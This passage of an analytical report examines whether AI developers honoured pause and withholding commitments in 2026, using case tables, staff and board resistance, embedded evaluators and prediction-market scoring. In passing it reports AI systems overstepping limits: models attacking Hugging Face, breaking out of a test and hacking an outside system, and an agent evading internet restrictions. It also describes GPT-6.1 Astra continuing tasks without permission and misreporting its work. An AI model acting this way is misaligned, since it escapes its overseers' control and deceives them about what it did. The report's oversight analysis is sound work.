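Other developers announced less. In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to the news report reproduced in Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In mid-September ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, saying that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had by then removed the withholding clause from its framework, so if Zuckerberg's account is accurate, the company withheld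 a model after dropping its promise to do so.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today. Developers often release models in stages for commercial reasons, so the initial restriction is not clearly an example of restraint.

xAI is not known to have paused or withheld anything. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five days after OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra. Musk expressed support in September for Amodei's call to slow down, but support costs nothing.

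### A refusal that a customer punished

In all of these cases, outside pressure favoured caution. Lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, the White House was designing a process for evaluating models before release, and a developer that slowed down could expect approval. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a useful comparison because the pressure there was against caution.

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which held a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors.

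The contract was worth about four days of Anthropic's sales in that quarter, so the larger risk was government retaliation, and nobody could have known in advance how severe that would be. Anthropic accepted that risk to keep specific written limits, yet in the same week it removed its unilateral pause clause. The contrast suggests that describing any company as one that keeps expensive promises is too broad. The Pentagon limits were clear, only one customer was asking Anthropic to drop them, and giving in would have been a public surrender. The pause clause was ambiguous, nobody could yet enforce it, and Anthropic could present its removal as a reform. Anthropic could also hope that refusing the Pentagon would win it other customers and goodwill among its staff, whereas pausing would help its rivals.

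### The cases side by side

| Decision | Prior written clause? | Threshold declared crossed? | What came first | How long | Cost | Who could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | None covering hacking | No | The company's own tests | February to June | Perhaps $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, plus some of its lead | Anyone could see it was not on general sale. Only Anthropic knew when it was ready |
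| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Yes, but not yet triggered | No | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Undisclosed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI slows Astra and holds its largest run | Yes | Not ruled out on 7 August, declared on 1 September | The attack, then test results | Run held until 28 August, release 27 days after the warning | Undisclosed | OpenAI, while outside testers could examine the model |
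| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, arguably | Yes, for Astra | A model's unauthorised internet access | Open-ended | Undisclosed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Not reported | Failed internal tests and earlier incidents | Open-ended | Undisclosed | Anyone could see there was no release, but not the reason |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Not for this delay | Only after the decision | Industry incidents and public pressure | At least six weeks | $0.2 billion to $10.3 billion | Anthropic, with legal liability for its prospectus |
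| Anthropic holds some general releases | Unclear | Not reported | Concern about misuse | Until classifiers improve | Undisclosed | Anyone could see a missing release, but not the reason |
| Meta delays Muse | No, after its rewrite | Not reported | Unclear | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Meta |
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms | Yes, limits on use | Not applicable | Pressure to give way | Ongoing limits | Contract of up to $200 million and other government business | The customer |

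Of the eight delays, pauses and withheld releases, Astra is the only case in which a developer had a clause, announced that a model might have met its threshold, and cited the framework as a reason for slowing down. Even then, the company's own models had carried out an attack a few weeks earlier.

### Would the small lapses have predicted this?

Anthropic's lapses were minor and it reported them itself, which suggested a company that takes its commitments seriously. The Mythos delay fits that expectation. Someone who relied on the February rewrite instead would have underestimated how much Anthropic was willing to hold back in the following months. Neither record was really tested as a predictor of whether Anthropic keeps costly promises, because it had not promised to withhold Mythos or delay pretraining. Its conduct is evidence of how often a company pauses voluntarily. Anthropic now appears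 to do so more often than pessimists assumed, but nobody outside the company knows how many delays it considered and rejected.

OpenAI's record was a better predictor, though of a particular kind of failure. In February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, critics accused it of skipping the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusation, which could have exposed it to millions of dollars in penalties. Five months later its models broke out of a test, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The situations were different, so the first lapse did not cause the second, but both concerned whether the company was guarding against its own models. The February dispute was an accurate sign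 of weak controls, but anyone who took it as proof that OpenAI would never slow down for safety would have been wrong within six months.

The February dispute also gave an early sign of how OpenAI would handle the Critical clause in August. Both times, the company relied on a reading of ambiguous text that allowed it to proceed, though in August it paused a good deal of work as well.

Meta delayed a model after openly dropping its withholding clause, which contradicts the simple forecast that low-stakes lapses predict conduct at costly thresholds. But the evidence for the delay is one remark by Meta's chief executive, who was arguing against a general slowdown and had a reason to make the company look careful. Google's disputed evaluation of Deep Think cannot be used to test the forecast, because Google has not announced a model that met a threshold and required a costly response.

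xAI had the worst record of cheap lapses and is the company with the least sign of restraint, which is what the pessimists would predict. It may also never have built a model that forced the choice, and a company that doesn't pause has not thereby broken a promise. The match could easily be luck. If records of small lapses had no bearing on restraint, and two of the five companies showed none, xAI would be one of the two 40% of the time. If Google's staged release counts as restraint, leaving xAI alone, the figure is 20%.

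Those odds wrongly treat the five companies as independent. All of them saw the same attack on Hugging Face and heard the same demands from Washington, so OpenAI's slowdown in August and Anthropic's in the autumn may be responses to the same shock. A year without such a shock would test developers differently, as would a pause long enough for a rival to take the lead, which no developer accepted in 2026.

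## Whether scrutiny and staff resistance grow with the stakes

Developers showed most of their restraint in 2026 while employees, journalists and legislators were watching closely. This suggests a reason to discount their small lapses. Hardly anybody notices a late safety report, and few employees would risk anything to prevent one. But if a company tried to release a model that its own rules forbade, staff would object, directors would step in, and it would face consequences from the press and regulators. On this view, the record of lapses only shows how companies behave when they face little scrutiny.

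The argument assumes that the people who could resist would find out in time and would want to stop the breach. It also assumes that their resistance would grow faster than the money at stake.

### Staff

The largest staff revolt at an AI developer supported the company's commercial interests. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned. He returned within five days. The signatories would have risked little by leaving, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had assured them of jobs. Staying under the old board endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Money may not have been their main motive, though, since the directors had given staff almost no explanation for the dismissal. The letter also accused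 the directors of saying that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

In May 2024 OpenAI's safety testers had one week to test GPT-4o. They wanted more time, but OpenAI did not delay the launch. Jan Leike, who had jointly led research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Complaints about the one-week test reached the *Washington Post* in July. A spokesperson told the paper that OpenAI had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

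That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over these risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who speak publicly when other channels fail. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Until a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

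Over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the first letter, and under 1% signed the second. The comparison is rough because the letters asked for different things, but differences in what signers risked probably explain some of the gap. People resist in large numbers when they have another job waiting and their colleagues' agreement, and an employee who opposes a profitable launch may have neither.

Staff have since become more willing to speak under their own names. In July 2026 employees of several developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it called for the ability to slow development later, not a pause now. One signatory, Dean Ball, expects even the slower pace to be much faster than today's. Another, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, and wants to use the extra time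 for outside audits, among other things. Thomas holds that view and still works at a developer, so the signatures are a poor guide to how many people would refuse to work on a particular model.

The best example of safety staff prevailing is GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the safety team found the model continuing tasks without permission, using outside tools when this was unsafe and misreporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She also said that making the model more persistent on hard tasks risked making it overstep its authority. But Jain was speaking publicly for the company, and no report shows executives pressing for release against her advice. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI listens to its safety team, at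 least within two months of a public disaster, but weaker evidence that the team could prevail over executives who wanted to release a model.

### What OpenAI's directors inferred from small failings

The directors who dismissed Altman had themselves reasoned from small failings to large ones. At the time they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said he could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one case, but after years of such cases the four directors could no longer believe what he told them.

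A board learns most of what it knows from the chief executive, and it would rely on the same person to tell it whether a model had crossed a threshold. If routine reports are unreliable, the directors cannot supervise the decision made at that threshold. This argument is better than the usual one about character because it holds whatever the chief executive's motives.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist*. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can lose trust in someone without having a particular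 unsafe product in mind. The disagreement is over whether the small failings were serious enough to act on, and outsiders have too little of the evidence to judge.

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. A board that blocked a launch would be in a stronger position if it could point to a failed test, but it would still face pressure from staff and investors, and its members would know they could lose their seats too.

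### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which greatly increased its number of investors. The offering raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. The law therefore allows directors to accept a costly pause but does not require them to, and courts rarely overturn a decision made by informed and disinterested directors.

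Shareholders can sue if they think the board has ignored that balance. In a listed company, holding $2 million of shares is enough to sue, which is about 18,800 shares at the 30 November price. An investor could sue over concerns about safety or over a delay, but either case would be hard to win.

Everyday pressure probably matters more. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and its employees can see what their shares are worth each day. At a costly threshold, the staff expected to resist would be among those with the most to lose if the share price fell. But the $81 billion makes Anthropic less dependent on investors for a while. OpenAI had no such reserve in 2023, and its investors could threaten it with the loss of both money and staff.

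### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can resist a developer's conduct only if they know about it. According to The Indian Express, the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September would have desks, badges, laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work.

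CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports Anthropic's terms, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives more detail. These terms are much better than those of a separate METR review, which started in August and measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published that review in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

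| | Embedded team, from October | Review of research speed, published 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, continuing | About 11 weeks |
| What they can see | Internal tools, and colleagues who may share information freely | Scores of unreleased models, computing data, staff surveys, about 15 interviews |
| What is excluded | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | The most sensitive interview topics and a few items of data |
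| Control over publication | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Anthropic could redact anything that was not public |
| What METR may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | That they happened, and whether its findings depend on them |

Anthropic has therefore delivered a good part of its promise within five weeks, to one evaluator. Organisations on its lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need its approval before they publish. thezvi thinks developers have not given full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people are too few. He says they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents,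 and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His firm works in the same business, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

METR's November review shows both the value and the limits of deep access. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI. These conclusions bear directly on Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is defined partly by a doubling of the pace.

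The review also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". No outsider could have made that criticism without seeing the private text. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey was too weak to show much about risk.

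Yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and said the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give rivals a roadmap and so increase the risk. His reason is serious and will apply even more strongly to later models.

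Earlier in the year METR had needed to withhold much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents could operate out of control inside developers, says that no undisclosed redactions affected its conclusions except where noted. The subjects differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but the public saw a smaller share of the evidence as the subject came closer to Anthropic's competitive advantage, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

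METR also depends on the developers' goodwill. It takes no payment from them, but it uses access and computing credits that they provide. It has acknowledged that its need for good relations shaped the pilot, which let developers withdraw silently and set a high bar for contesting redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. xAI did not, so scrutiny is weakest for the developer with the worst record of small lapses, which suggests it needs scrutiny most.

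### What the law protects

If evaluators miss something, an employee may still report it. California's SB 53 protects such reports by staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These staff can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with power to investigate. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and tell directors about the reports.

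An engineer on a training team who sees a test cut short may fall outside this provision and have to rely on California's general protection for people who report suspected illegality. Neither rule clearly covers someone who goes to the press. A breach of a purely voluntary promise may not be illegal.

Listing also gives employees more protection. Federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An Anthropic employee who learns that the company has misled investors about a model's safety now has stronger legal cover, and possibly a financial reward, for reporting it. But these protections cover reports of deception, and a company that openly tells investors it will release a risky model has not deceived them.

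### Whether resistance outruns temptation

Public attention clearly grows with the stakes. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their promises to pause and demanded that they keep them. Anthropic had since withdrawn the 2023 promise he quoted, so a developer can still face public pressure over a clause it has rewritten. OpenAI had already tightened its controls on Astra, and it began releasing the model within a month. Scrutiny seems to have improved the safeguards without preventing the launch.

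Having several groups watching a developer helps less than it appears to if they all depend on the same information. Suppose staff, directors, journalists and regulators each have a 30% chance of stopping a breach they know about. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But if the crucial test result has only a 40% chance of leaving the small group that saw it, the chance of stopping the breach falls to 0.4 × 76%, or about 30%. These numbers are invented, but the dependence on shared information is realistic, because the most ambiguous part of a threshold decision is also the most private.

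On present evidence, resistance rises with the stakes, but nothing shows that it rises faster than temptation. It has been strongest after a visible incident and when the people resisting had little to lose. Neither condition would hold if a developer interpreted an unclear result in its own favour just before a valuable launch, with rivals close behind.

Better records could show whether scrutiny and resistance grow with the stakes. Developers could log every formal objection to a launch or training run, the estimated value at stake and whether the objection changed the decision. Embedded evaluators could then publish the totals without revealing anything confidential. Suppose 12 of 30 objections to minor launches led to a delay, compared with 2 of 10 objections to major ones. That would suggest that objections are less effective when the stakes are higher, although numbers this small could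 easily differ by chance, so researchers would need to pool several companies' logs. They could also measure the time between an alarm and the response. When an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If staff take longer to stop more valuable runs, that would suggest that the temptation to continue is outweighing their caution.

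## Forecasting whether a developer would honour a pause or withholding trigger

Until developers keep such logs, forecasters must rely on coarser evidence. People have been estimating the chance of a safety pause since 2023, mostly on sites where users bet or submit probabilities, and some of their estimates can be checked against the events of 2026.

### The forecasts and their scores

The question with the most forecasters is *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probabilities. It would resolve yes if one of these developers announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In 2025, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. Manifold, where users bet play money, copied the question as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training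 runs*. Fewer than 60 people traded on it, and the market's probability was 4% at one time and 12% at another.

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, used a much broader condition. Under the terms of Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the chance of this happening before 2027 stood at 13%, according to *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing on the cryptocurrency service Solflare.

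The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If Kalshi's event happened, the 13% forecast scores (1 − 0.13)² = 0.76, which is very poor.

| Event forecast | Date of forecast | Probability | Outcome under the wording | Brier score |
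|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of all large training runs before 2026 (Metaculus) | 2025 | 2.5% | No known announcement | 0.0006 |
| The same event (Manifold) | 2025 | 4% and 12% | No known announcement | 0.002 and 0.014 |
| Any safety pause by four developers before 2027 (Kalshi) | June 2026 | 13% | Yes, in August | 0.76 |
| Safety pause or delay by a very large company before 2027 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 25% | Yes, in November | 0.56 |
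| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October (Polymarket) | 10 October 2026 | 40% | Disputable | 0.16 if no, 0.36 if yes |

These outcomes come from comparing each question's wording with events up to 4 December 2026, and the platforms may settle them differently. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* notes that traders complained that the Kalshi question was subjective and depended on media coverage.

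Neither the good scores for 2025 nor the bad scores for 2026 prove much. Anyone who gives a low probability to an unusual event scores well in a year when it doesn't happen. Events with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight, and the attack on Hugging Face probably contributed to both 2026 misses.

Some of the prices also come from very few traders. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* had only three, and its *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* had five. In the ASL-4 market, the chance was 50% before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half. These cannot both be right, because the chance cannot be lower for a later deadline.

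### The market on Anthropic's own clause

One prediction market came close to the question of whether a written clause would cause a pause. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that there was a reasonable chance that the company's security commitments would make it pause. A sceptic then opened a market on Manifold, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, on whether those commitments would delay Anthropic's scaling by at least a month. The two would settle the answer together, and they named five other people to make the decision if they disagreed.

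The market price was 21% in early 2025. One commenter expected Anthropic to pause for a month or two, make a token effort and carry on, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problem at about 5%. Another asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped its commitments. The first replied that the answer would then be No unless the new commitments were stricter in roughly every respect, because the old ones "did indeed not really matter". By April 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten its policy, the price was close to zero. If the answer is No, the 21% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04.

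Anthropic had already changed a smaller promise in the same way. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third (ASL-3). Anthropic removed that promise before releasing its first ASL-3 model. It answered that its policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn when a model was approaching them.

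Several critics say they foresaw the February 2026 rewrite, but few had published a forecast that anyone could score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said afterwards that he had been right to call the policy empty. Readers who looked for a written prediction could not find one, although one reader recalled him making it aloud to more than thirty people in 2024. Such a prediction may show insight, but without a date and a probability it cannot be compared with the 21%.

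Predictions that Anthropic would never act alone have done worse. In October 2026, thezvi read the company's prospectus to mean that it would not, but a month later Anthropic announced a six-week training delay that did not depend on any rival. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also raised the standards it required before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Six weeks is short, so the prediction may still hold for a longer pause.

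### One company's conduct under four wordings

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 could count as a pause or not, depending on how a forecaster words the question.

OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, so the answer to a question about any pause, like Kalshi's, is yes. The answer is arguably also yes for a question about pausing all runs above a certain size, like Metaculus's, because Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. The length of the pause does not matter under the rules that Manifold copied from Metaculus. If the deadline had been a year later, the 2.5% forecast might have turned out as badly as Kalshi's 13%.

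Whether OpenAI made a pause that its framework required depends on when its duty to halt began, which the framework leaves unclear. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept a pause until the framework's conditions were met, because OpenAI published no measurable standard for its safeguards. A stricter question on Manifold was about an agreement between frontier companies not to advance capabilities for at least a month. Withheld releases do not count towards it, and no such agreement exists.

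Eligibility rules also determine which companies count. Manifold's question about a very large company required a market value above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI was privately held in August, so it did not clearly qualify. Anthropic qualified once its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay.

Only the last two of the four wordings test whether a developer keeps its commitments. A forecaster can therefore assign a high probability to "any pause" and a very low probability to a clause ever stopping a company.

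### Breaking the forecast into steps

A clause leads to a pause only if four things happen in order. The clause must still exist when a model reaches the threshold, and the developer must then declare that the model has reached it, judge its own protections insufficient, and stop. The probability of a pause is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened.

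Suppose a developer has a clause today and will eventually build a model that crosses the threshold. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 60%, 50% and 60%, the chance that the clause causes a pause is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9%.

| Step | Chance that it happens | Share of cases that end here | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause still exists | 50% | 50% | The developer rewrote it first |
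| The developer declares the threshold crossed | 60% | 20% | It missed or denied the crossing |
| It judges its protections insufficient | 50% | 15% | It judged them adequate and went ahead |
| It stops | 60% | 6% | It openly broke its promise |
| All four | | 9% | |

Only 6% of cases end in an open breach, so a forecaster can give low probabilities both to the company breaking its promise and to the promise stopping the company. Some of the 15% are good outcomes, because a developer that builds strong protections in time has achieved the clause's purpose.

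Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the forecaster treats the steps as independent. Suppose that half of developers are reliable, with probabilities of 80%, 80%, 50% and 90%, and half are unreliable, with 20%, 40%, 50% and 30%. The averages match the figures in the table, and multiplying them gives 9%. But a reliable developer pauses 28.8% of the time and an unreliable one 1.2%, so the true average is 15%. A company that has kept its clause unchanged is more likely to be one that would honour it, so the later probabilities should be higher.

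A developer that declares a threshold may be less likely to find its protections insufficient. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, a machine-generated forecast, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will formally declare a next-tier threshold, or activate the matching safeguards, by 21 May 2027. The most likely route in the forecast is activating the safeguards, and, as with Astra, there might then be nothing left to pause for. The answer to Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* was Yes within days of Claude Opus 4's launch in May 2025, and the launch went ahead.

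### Which steps small lapses inform

Most small lapses are evidence about the first three steps. When a developer weakens its framework without announcing it, that suggests the clause may not survive. Anthropic's incomplete 2024 tests are evidence about whether a developer would notice a crossing. OpenAI's reading of its misalignment safeguards in February 2026 concerned the third step, whether protections were required at all. Only xAI's release of a coding model that failed the company's own numerical condition resembles the last step. A late safety report fits none of the steps well, except as a sign of weak organisation that might also affect testing.

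In the example with two kinds of developer, the odds formula implies that a lapse with a likelihood ratio of 0.625 lowers the share of reliable developers from 50% to 38%, and the chance of a pause from 15% to about 12%. A lapse with a ratio of 0.0625, such as a deliberate breach that a reliable company would almost never commit, lowers the chance of a pause to about 3%. Most of the lapses on record have ratios closer to 0.625.

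### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate. The candidates here suggest different estimates. AI companies could document just over half of what they had promised the White House, but most of those promises were easy to keep. Industrial disasters are a poor source because investigators begin with cases that failed. Treaties that demand deep cuts with little enforcement more closely resemble a commitment to pause or withhold a model, but nobody has a fair count of how often states keep them.

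The developers' own record is the most relevant reference class, and it includes enough clauses to give a useful estimate of how often they survive. Of the five developers whose clauses appear in this history, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have removed or drastically narrowed their main one. OpenAI still has its promise to halt, and Google DeepMind has a threshold with a vaguer trigger. This suggests that about 40% of such clauses survive two or three years. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which is a reason to expect further losses.

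Protections fell short in one of the four declared crossings considered here. With Astra, OpenAI held work back because its protections were not yet in place. In the other three, Anthropic's in May 2025 and OpenAI's in July 2025 and February 2026, the developers launched with safeguards they judged adequate or not required.

The final step has hardly any cases, so the outside classes should count for more there. One way to combine the two is to treat the outside estimate as if it came from a certain number of real cases. Suppose an observer thinks organisations keep expensive, unenforced promises 30% of the time and gives that belief the weight of four cases, or 1.2 promises kept out of four. Counting Astra as a promise kept raises the estimate to 2.2 / 5 = 44%, while counting it as a breach lowers it to 1.2 / 5 = 24%. If the observer gives the outside estimate the weight of twenty cases,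 counting Astra as kept raises it only to 7 / 21 = 33%. How Astra is counted therefore matters less the more weight an observer gives to historical comparisons.

### An optimist and a pessimist on 2026

An optimist and a pessimist would accept the same facts about 2026 but stress different ones. The optimist would point out that OpenAI applied its existing definition of Critical to Astra, that developers declared thresholds as a precaution, and that OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The pessimist would point out that three developers had abandoned clauses, that OpenAI made its formal designation only once its new controls were in place, and that its pauses followed security incidents.

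| Step | Starting example | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause still exists | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| The developer declares the threshold crossed | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| It judges its protections insufficient | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| It stops | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| The clause causes a pause | 9% | 19% | 1.4% |

The optimist's estimate is about thirteen times the pessimist's, though they differ by at most 40 percentage points on any step. In proportional terms, they disagree most about whether a developer would ever conclude that its own protections are inadequate, a question that gets less attention than whether it would stop.

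The record supports the pessimist on the survival of clauses (40%) and on insufficient protections (25%), but the optimist on declarations (80%). With 60% for the last step, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6, or about 5%. This rough estimate covers only pauses that a clause causes. Both readers should put the chance of some safety pause at some developer in 2027 far above Kalshi's 13%, because such pauses happened repeatedly in 2026 without a clause that clearly required them.

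### Events that should move the forecast

The most useful events for forecasting are those to which optimists and pessimists assign different probabilities. One will come in January, when Anthropic either starts its delayed training or extends the delay. Suppose a sincere company would extend it 40% of the time and an insincere one 10%. An extension would then raise a 50% estimate that the company is sincere to 80%, while a start on schedule would lower it only to 40%. Either result would be evidence more about voluntary restraint than about compliance with pause or withholding clauses.

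| Event to watch | Step it informs | How the forecast should move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic meets or misses its safety roadmap goals of 1 January (monitoring) and 15 January (pacing) | Declaration and protections | Slightly, since the goals are not binding |
| Anthropic's next risk report, due around February 2027, names a model that has crossed the AI research threshold | Declaration | Up, especially if the report also admits that protections are incomplete |
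| OpenAI's rewritten framework keeps the promise to halt and adds a measurable standard | Survival of the clause | Up, or sharply down if the promise disappears |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra and publishes what it fixed | Protections | Up if outsiders can check the fix, down if it gives no reasons |
| A developer weakens a clause within weeks of a launch it would have blocked | Survival of the clause | Sharply down |
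| A developer stays paused under a clause while a rival overtakes it | Stopping | Sharply up |

FutureSearch shows why the wording of the February report will matter. Anthropic's November statement to investors named no model, so it does not settle a question about a model crossing the threshold. If Anthropic keeps making company-wide declarations like this, outsiders may never be able to check a particular model's training or release against a clause.

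Forecasters could write better questions by naming the developer and the clause, requiring a public statement that the clause is the reason for stopping, setting a minimum length such as thirty days, and deciding in advance how a rewritten clause counts. Hubinger and the sceptic settled most of these points for their market in 2023. It is still the most informative market on the subject, even though no more than about thirty traders set its price in early 2025.
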